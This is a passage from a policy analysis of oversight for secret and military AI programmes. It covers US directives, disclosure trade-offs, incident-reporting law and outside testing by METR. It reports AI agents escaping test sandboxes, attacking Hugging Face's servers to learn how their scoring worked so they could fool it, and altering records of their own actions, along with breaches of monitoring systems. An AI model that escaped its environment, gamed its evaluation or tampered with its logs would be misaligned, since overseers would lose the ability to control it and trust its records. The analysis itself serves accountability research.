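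Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead describes the new policy as more cautious than the administration's earlier hands-off approach, citing its demand for rigorous testing and evaluation. That is a fair comparison with 2025. But the memorandum calls for tests of whether systems are secure, reliable, available and able to work together. A model could pass all of these and still identify the wrong people as targets if the definition of reliable did not include correct target identification.

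### What the government has issued since June

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 90 days, which fell on 3 September 2026, for an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. By early December neither the directive nor the governance policy seems to have appeared in public. The annex may well exist, since only people with clearances would know. (The 2024 memorandum had a classified annex too.)

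The missing governance policy matters most for the comparison with 2024. It must include reporting requirements and be as consistent as is "appropriate" with rules for other federal systems, such as M-25-21. If its drafters followed those rules closely, they would restore inventories and minimum safeguards much like those in the 2024 framework, but if they decided that little of M-25-21 was appropriate, nothing public would replace the framework. Agencies may meanwhile be following internal rules they wrote under the old memorandum, because under NSPM-11 they are to update those only after the new guidance arrives.

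A joint strategy for managing AI risk and a standard set of testing and evaluation methods were also due by 3 October. Officials must send both to the White House for review before publication, but they have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". An overseer should ask for all of these documents by name, including the annex, because an agency can truthfully answer a vaguer request by saying that its policy is under review.

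### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can meet this standard by assessing an area and deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026), the directive also requires weapons to work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow someone to stop them and resist enemy tampering.

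Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy defence secretary can waive these approvals for an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets a human has selected do not need them.

Congress has attached reporting duties to the directive through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it passes every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how these duties built up. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. Until 2029 it must also report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 added a requirement to give notice of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that names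 the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, with a classified annex if necessary.

A legislative aide can use these notices to find out what the public cannot. If the Pentagon met its September deadline, the committees should have had the notice by early October. Reporters get much less information. After the 2023 revision, a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

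The directive is poorly suited to general-purpose models. Suppose Heron analyses drone footage and lists 300 buildings as probable command posts. An officer has an hour to check the list, or 12 seconds per building, and approves 240, which pilots then strike with guided bombs. Because a human selected every target, no weapon was autonomous and the directive did not require senior review, although Heron made most of the important judgements. In his letter, Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by the weapons themselves.

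Analysts disagree about how much to change the definitions. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring Heron's list under review. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead. The wider definition seems better for safety, but it could require the same senior officials to review a great deal of ordinary military software.

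The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

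The people running these weapons may change as well. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants a single Autonomous Warfare Command to reach an initial operating capability by October 2027. The command's planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Anyone tracing responsibility for a drone programme in 2027 will need to check whether it has moved to the new command.

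### Rules that bind and rules that advise

The Pentagon's general principles for AI are weaker than Directive 3000.09. In 2021 it set out six tenets of responsible AI in a memo that covers matters such as verification and monitoring. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten of more than 300 AI projects, surveying one official from each. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the review's director, Alissa Czyz, says the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction.

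Most of the ten officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people and had filled three posts by February. Ten officials are too few to represent 300 projects, and some of their systems were at an early stage. Still, officials have little reason to prioritise a memo when nobody checks, and the department's leadership has stressed speed.

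Congress has started to turn advice into duties. Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The section sets no level of performance and leaves the Pentagon to write its own standards, so it need not contradict the Congressional Research Service's statement in April that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability.

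Section 1533 also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these exclusions may cover some of the most powerful and consequential systems. A model that an agency trained in-house for 40 targeting analysts would escape the mandatory assessment because it has too few users. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved further rules in the summer.

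### Britain

Britain relies mainly on policy and older statutes. The Ministry of Defence's rules for AI are in JSP 936, a 2024 policy document that makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry. It binds staff as other ministry policy does, but gives outsiders no right to inspect anything.

Intelligence agencies face firmer rules on data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs how they intercept communications and keep large sets of personal data, and an independent commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, inspects their compliance. If a British agency trained a model on intercepted calls, as Israel's Unit 8200 did, the commissioner could examine how it obtained and used the calls. His role would barely extend, if at all, to checking whether the model interpreted them correctly. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for datasets in which people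 have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to train AI on such data.

British overseers therefore have good access and real powers over how agencies collect data, but much less over the reliability of what they build from it. Surveillance law in other countries tends to have the same limit, because legislators wrote it to protect privacy.

### The case for the chain of command

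The American government responds to complaints about missing overseers by saying it already has a system of accountability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president they elect to the soldier. Commanders and agency heads answer for what happens at every level below them.

This argument has considerable merit. Commanders can see secret systems that an outside inspector could not enter without months of vetting, and they can stop using one immediately. Unlike a safety consultant, they can also be disciplined for misusing it. The argument is strongest against the idea that AI companies should set the limits. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and if a company may decide which lawful military operations its software will support, a future company with worse judgement may do so too. The White House also argues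 that earlier rules were slow, and Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded within days in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objected that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so, whereas the 2024 framework set out prohibited uses and concrete steps. It also noted that the accountability clause refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. People who think an agency has ignored the memorandum cannot enforce it in court, because it includes a clause under which it creates no enforceable rights. That clause is standard in presidential memoranda,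 so it does not show any particular hostility to oversight.

EPIC's first objection is the stronger one. A commander can answer only for failures he learns about, and he learns about them through specific duties to test, monitor and report. The Army's commanders were accountable for their helicopters near Washington, but before the 2025 collision their safety systems held no record of the near misses on the route. Three of the ten officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their AI systems. Holding a general responsible for such a system may prompt him to ask whether anyone monitors it, but it may also discourage him from finding out.

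Voters have the same problem. They can punish a president for a failure they hear about during his term, but officials can keep a military AI system's errors classified for ten years or more. Congress can hear sooner, which makes the notices about Directive 3000.09 valuable, but those notices do not cover a model that only recommends targets or analyses intercepts.

The 2024 framework would not have fully solved this. Its governance boards, chief AI officers and inventories were all inside the agencies, and no agency is publicly known to have released an inventory. When the framework came out, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that it left national security agencies to police themselves. Biden's version of self-regulation had more rules and better records, which would have given an outside inspector something to check, but it did not create that role.

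## Deciding what stays secret and what must be reported

A government that wanted outsiders to check its AI systems would first have to decide which records it could release. Most of what an outsider needs to judge a model's safety would be of little use to an enemy. An enemy would most want the model itself, which few overseers need to hold. The difficult cases lie between these two. So far companies and agencies have mostly decided those cases themselves, and the best-documented AI accident of 2026 became public only because the two companies involved chose to report it.

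### What disclosure would cost

One way to sort a programme's information is to ask what each item would let a rival or attacker do that they could not do already, and how long that advantage would last.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. Algorithms, the methods for training and running a model, are also valuable, but they are harder to guard because a researcher can leave with an idea in her head. The other items describe the model without giving anyone the means to build it.

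| Information | What disclosure would cost | A reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival gets the whole model, permanently | Secret, even from most overseers |
| Algorithms | Rivals save research time | Secret, but open to cleared evaluators |
| Capabilities | Rivals learn what is possible and may speed up | General level public, details to overseers |
| Safety arguments | Little, except where they describe monitoring | Public, with short cuts |
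| Test results | Little for totals, much for the exact inputs that cause failure | Totals public, failing inputs to cleared evaluators |
| Incidents | Embarrassment, and real danger until someone repairs the fault | Overseer within days, public after the repair |
| Rules of use | Little for prohibitions, more for exact limits an enemy could exploit | Prohibitions public |

A single document often mixes details that should stay secret with details that can be reported. For example, a memo might describe how a targeting model mistook lorries for missile launchers in fog. An enemy could exploit the exact visibility at which the errors begin, but could do much less with the fact that the error rate was four times the permitted level, that the army withdrew the model for six weeks, and that it then passed a second test. American officials already have to mark classified documents portion by portion,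 so releasing the less sensitive portions would need no new procedure.

Officials sometimes reply that individually harmless disclosures can reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, a rival who saw a programme's test scores every month could work out how fast it was improving. This is a fair reason to publish some figures late or in ranges, but not to withhold them from a cleared overseer. The concern also weakens with time, and the default classification period of ten years is far longer than most AI models stay in service.

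### The case against training AGI in secret

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for much more openness. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks a company may well train one before the end of the decade and would by default keep it secret for months. He put the usual gap between a new capability and its announcement at three to nine months, and expects leaders to lengthen it because they fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down.

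During those months a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outsiders because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo worries most that the system might have the wrong goals. Developers can usually notice and repair a fault, but a system with the wrong goals might try to stop them, and if it were more capable than they were, that single fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even if the system did exactly what it was told, the small group giving the orders would have unprecedented power.

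He would still keep the weights secret, but the public would know what the latest systems could do and could read the developer's safety case. Employees could criticise it publicly without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company was using internally. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety questions.

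The main objection to disclosure is that it helps rivals, and Kokotajlo used to hold this view. He now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening whether or not the American public does.

That answer applies better to Beijing than to domestic competitors, which don't have a state's spies. Published scores would show them which line of research had worked and help them raise money to follow it. Wide access to the leader's model might also let them train their own models on its answers. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time this would save them.

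How much a shorter lead matters depends on what the leading project would do with the time. Suppose it is six months ahead and openness shortens that lead by two months. If it would have spent the six months on testing, two months of testing are lost. If it would have spent them building a stronger model, the world loses very little and gains many critical readers. Kokotajlo in effect assumes the second case, which seems more likely while companies are competing hard.

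Publishing a safety case would be worthwhile even if he is wrong about the race, because an argument that a model is safe does not show anyone how to build it. Giving ten thousand researchers access to the model is riskier. Monitoring would help, but a researcher testing whether a model will assist an attack types much the same requests as an attacker. A classified programme could publish an edited safety case now, but it could not plausibly admit ten thousand academics.

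### Four levels of openness

The AI 2040 plan goes further and also covers how much AI research should be public. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow down, and that each must be able to check on the other without trusting it.

Its most open option is "total research transparency". Companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments immediately, but keep the weights and much of the training data private. To stop anyone smuggling out the weights, the plan would cap the data leaving a research site at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to send. A public database would also hold a copy of everything that left.

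Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a secure perimeter alongside American and Chinese auditors, whose redacted reports would be released. Under the stricter "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors would live on site and could not leave or send messages out. The last option is to ban large-scale AI research, which would leave much less to oversee.

The planners' best guess is that 67 percent of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. They call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. If the figures are even close, filtering protects secrets less than one might expect, because researchers who go home take their ideas with them. Only confining the researchers makes a large difference, and the outside world then has to rely entirely on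 the auditors.

The planners recommend total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. When research is secret, officials can get technical advice only from people with access, most of whom work for the companies those officials regulate. The planners concede that companies might avoid studying their own models' misbehaviour if they could not keep the results private. They also expect the leading companies and much of the executive branch to resist total transparency.

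The plan assumes an agreement that does not exist, so nobody overseeing a military programme today can choose total transparency. Filtered transparency is closer to what an overseer could get, and its value depends on who controls the redactions. Anthropic controlled them when METR examined its research.

### Government control and the Manhattan Project

Some people would rather move the most advanced AI work into a government project, and their best argument is that the government could better protect it from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help. A single project could also end the race among American companies, and its leaders would answer to an elected president instead of shareholders. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security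 Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

However, a single project would have no domestic competitor to spot its mistakes. The government would own the technology, promote it and judge its safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear weapons. American regulators have been somewhat more lenient with public plants than with private ones. Kokotajlo argues that once a president has joined a secret project, he is likely to regard anyone who exposes its problems as a traitor. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that an incautious project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

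Both sides can cite the Manhattan Project. People who want AGI quickly admire it because it produced a working bomb in about three years. But its secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, and worked much better against Congress, where officials told only a few leaders. Kokotajlo says the officials kept quiet partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money. Secrecy can easily be weaker against a foreign intelligence service than against a legislature, since a legislature does not employ spies.

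The comparison is less helpful on safety. Before the first test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they could calculate from known physics that it would not. Nobody can yet calculate what goals a model will have when its training ends. Companies in several countries also already know how to build AI, so a government project would start with much less to hide than the bomb project did.

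If a government did build such a project, Hastings-Woodhouse would want it to have seven safety features, the most detailed of which covers how technical teams report warning signs to senior leaders. The teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance or "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing. At the time of her study, OpenAI's safety framework set that factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would trigger six reports under OpenAI's factor, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

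The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for stopping work, to give leaders time to think. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve the dispute, and someone else would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

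Her project would also have a board with binding authority and rules for pausing that either staff or leaders could invoke. Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the risk. Other staff would track rival countries, plan for crises such as the theft of the weights, and develop ways to verify an international agreement. The board would limit the authority of AI systems doing research for the project.

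These features would have addressed the Army's problem near Washington, where commanders never saw the near misses on the helicopter route. But all the reports go to people inside the project, so outsiders would learn only what the board, the executive branch or Congress decided to pass on.

### Who reported the Hugging Face break-in

Even a very secret programme can report its accidents to someone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review of nine safety-critical industries, lists the choices in designing a reporting system: its purpose, who reports to whom, which types of event count, how close to causing harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. A serious incident in 2026 tested several of these choices at once.

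In July, OpenAI models being tested got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then, the company had established that an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack, but not which model the agent used. It had also hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

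OpenAI, which was running the test, did not know at first that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. An internal monitoring alert followed on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its models were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI found out about a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

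In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to steal the answers to their test. On 28 July it added that they had also used four accounts on other companies' services. Modal, a cloud company whose infrastructure the models had used, gave its own description of the incident, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI dated its corrections, and Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a company should do this so readers can see what it knew and when.

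On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, which the security company CrowdStrike had helped it check, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas people had previously believed there were one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, not to get the answers, which they could already produce. They had also altered records of their own actions.

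OpenAI set the limits of the outside review by METR and Redwood. The reviewers had very good access to events from 7 to 13 July but no power to ask for more. The activity leading up to the attack began in May, so the public has only OpenAI's version of the earlier weeks. OpenAI also left out the instructions it gave the models, which Forlini calls a notable omission.

This was one of several escapes in 2026. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than he had asked. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that month that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed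 such failures. The others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them.

### Why no law clearly required a report

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the July break-in meets the definition. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

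KQED reads the exception for tests as covering the whole episode. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more convincing, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to meet.

In July, outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The August analysis showed that they had, which strengthens the argument that the law applied. But if California's 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, it ended on 4 August, three weeks before anyone outside could read that analysis. Under the law, the duty to report depends on facts that often come out only after someone reports.

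Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. A company could send a short notice at first and a full account once it had dealt with the problem. Officials would have powers to investigate, and firm rules would protect confidential information. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, point out that there is no federal duty to report on internal models. They suggest that Congress ask every developer how often in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the developer disclosed to anyone. A legislative aide could send the same two questions to the Pentagon.

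The argument for leaving reporting voluntary is that requiring it can backfire. Laseter, quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, wants policy to maximise rapid disclosure and warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information. This is a good argument against punishing companies for the accidents they report, but a weaker one against a duty to report, because companies that speak up now attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, stresses in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the public knows about the incident only because both companies volunteered it.

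### If both parties had been secret

Suppose an intelligence agency had run the same test, and its models had broken into a classified laboratory. The laboratory would probably still have caught the intruder, since Hugging Face did with its own monitoring. It would then have classified the breach as a vulnerability and very likely suspected a foreign state. The agency might have received its own alert a week later, as OpenAI did, and learned that its models had got out. But the two reports would have gone into separate files, and nobody would have connected them unless someone was cleared to read both. In the worst case, the government might have retaliated against a country that had done nothing.

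The agency's explanation might also have been wrong. OpenAI's first account of its models' goals lasted until outside researchers read the transcripts. In a secret programme, that account would probably have become permanent, and engineers would have guarded the test answers more carefully while the models kept trying to deceive the scoring system.

A more likely accident is that a secret programme's models break into an ordinary company. If the models that broke into Hugging Face had come from such a programme, the public would have known only what the company announced on 16 July. Hugging Face suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without any, and the police would have looked for a criminal. They might eventually have traced the attack to the agency running the programme, but the agency would have had ways to stop them if it wanted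 to.

Other developers would also have lost out. OpenAI told a software supplier about the flaws its models had found so that the supplier could fix them for everyone. An intelligence agency would have been tempted to keep the flaws secret and use them itself.

Secrecy does harm in these cases mostly because no single office sees all the reports. An office with the right to receive incident reports from every secret programme, and reports of unexplained intrusions from everyone else, could have connected the two halves of the July incident without publishing either.

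### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The most specific proposal for military AI suppliers is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

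*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies to tell the Pentagon, among other things, who has access to their weights, any theft or sabotage, and times when models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour after discovering that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations.

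If the bill had been law in July, and OpenAI's contracts had brought it within the definition, the break-in would probably have counted as worrying behaviour. If OpenAI had judged it material on 20 July, its notice would have been due on 27 July, six days after it actually told the public. The duty would matter more for a company inclined to say nothing, but that company would still decide for itself when a problem became material, so the regulations would need to define "material" tightly.

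When the Pentagon received a 72-hour notice, the secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees in Congress, which could therefore learn of a theft within about ten days of its discovery. That duty does not appear to extend to the seven-day reports, so the committees might not hear about a model that had deceived its operators.

The sponsors want the bill for different reasons, which may explain its design. Banks emphasises spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The bill would require companies to report to the Pentagon, but it would not require the Pentagon to report its own failures with the same models, or with models it had retrained on secret data.

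The House's version of the annual defence bill, which passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, comes closer to filling that gap. It would set up a programme to track and analyse AI incidents across the department, from development to operations, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November House Republicans also proposed a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says this board could recommend changes but not enforce them, much like the board that investigates air crashes.

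The Banks–Gillibrand bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and remains a proposal. Unless both houses pass it or add it to the defence act, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The defence act is probably the bill's best chance, and Banks told Fox in August that he had worked on a similar reporting duty for that act.

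## Having AI systems tested by people outside the programme

Testers try to find faults before something goes wrong, whereas incident reports reach overseers only afterwards. Every serious AI developer tests its own models, but in 2026 outsiders given access inside the companies found weaknesses that the developers' staff had missed. They also found that a risk report had understated the risks. The organisation under test usually decided what the outsiders could see and publish, however, and none of the outsiders had the power to keep a frontier model out of use.

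### Five decisions

If an army wants an outside opinion on a model that finds missile launchers in drone footage, somebody has to choose and pay the tester, and decide what it may examine, who reads the findings, and what happens if they are bad. Left to itself, the army would make all of these decisions. It could then truthfully say that outside experts had tested the model, even if it had hired a contractor hoping for more army work, given it the finished model and 500 sample images for a week, read the report in private, and sent the model to the front despite bad findings.

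In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them. METR avoids the payment half of that problem. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had pledged about $71 million in six months. A company therefore cannot threaten METR's income, but it can deny METR further access, which is nearly as serious for an organisation that studies unreleased models.

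A tester who can only send a model questions may learn that it fails, but not why it fails or whether its makers already knew. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning those models write out before answering, and unpublished information about how the companies use and monitor them.

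The four companies could not veto the report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not think central. Few testers are this candid, and a tester whose contract forbids publication cannot publicly disclose such influences.

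### What a second tester is worth

Suppose a programme's own testers and an outside team each miss any given flaw 30 percent of the time. If the two teams' errors are unrelated, both miss the flaw 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time, so adding the outside team cuts the expected number of undetected flaws by 70 percent.

Two teams' errors are usually related, because people with the same training tend to look in the same places. Statisticians measure the link with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for two equally good teams that always miss the same flaws. If each team misses a flaw with probability p and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both miss it is p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at 0.3 and r at 0.5, the chance is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5 percent.

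| Correlation between the teams' errors | Flaws per 100 that both miss | Flaws per 100 that only the outsiders catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 25.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the outsiders catch half as many of the flaws insiders miss as they would at zero. A team that missed 65 percent of flaws, but for reasons unrelated to the insiders' reasons, would do just as well, also leaving 19.5 percent undetected (0.3 × 0.65). An agency that hires its own former engineers as outside testers may lose much of the benefit of their skill because they share the insiders' assumptions.

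Shared information has the same effect as shared training. If insiders supply the test questions, outsiders will miss whatever the questions leave out. AI adds a further difficulty because the system being tested can interfere with the evidence. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face altered records of their own actions, so two teams that relied on those records would have missed the same things. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as they protect their security systems.

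Nobody has measured miss rates or correlations like these for AI testing, so the figures only illustrate the point. There is some evidence that outsiders' errors differ from insiders'. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI for three weeks, and had also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies have far more staff who could have looked, and had far more than three weeks to do so.

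### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public test of confidential review. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find each model's faults.

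*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Anthropic shared with METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, and internal staff surveys. It also allowed about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones, and refused a few requests. METR's view of what might slow progress down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter visit would probably have produced a different report.

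METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and Infobae reports that METR's rough estimate was 80 percent.

METR also corrected Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR got 1.9 on the same kind of test scores by including models that Anthropic had not released. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reported. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because people answer such polls carelessly and one person's gain is not the whole company's. In May, METR (2026)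 had already concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

Even with this much access, the outside reviewers could make the same mistake as the company. The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of an index of test scores, and METR acknowledged that such an index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress.

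Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from a report of about 100 pages. METR kept the right to describe its access, to say that the company had made redactions, and to say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. They did depend on it, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive and argued that helping rivals go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but METR had no way to appeal if Anthropic removed more than that. Someone with no stake in the result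 could have read the redacted and unredacted versions and said whether the company had removed too much.

It is hard to tell whether the assessment changed anything. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic might have made the same statement without METR's involvement.

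Most of these terms could carry over to a secret programme. A cleared evaluator could agree in advance to release one unclassified page stating what it saw, what the agency refused to show it, and whether its conclusion relies on classified evidence. The page would help an enemy very little. Confidential testing does carry the risk that attackers will steal from the outside evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

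### Embedded evaluators and accredited auditors

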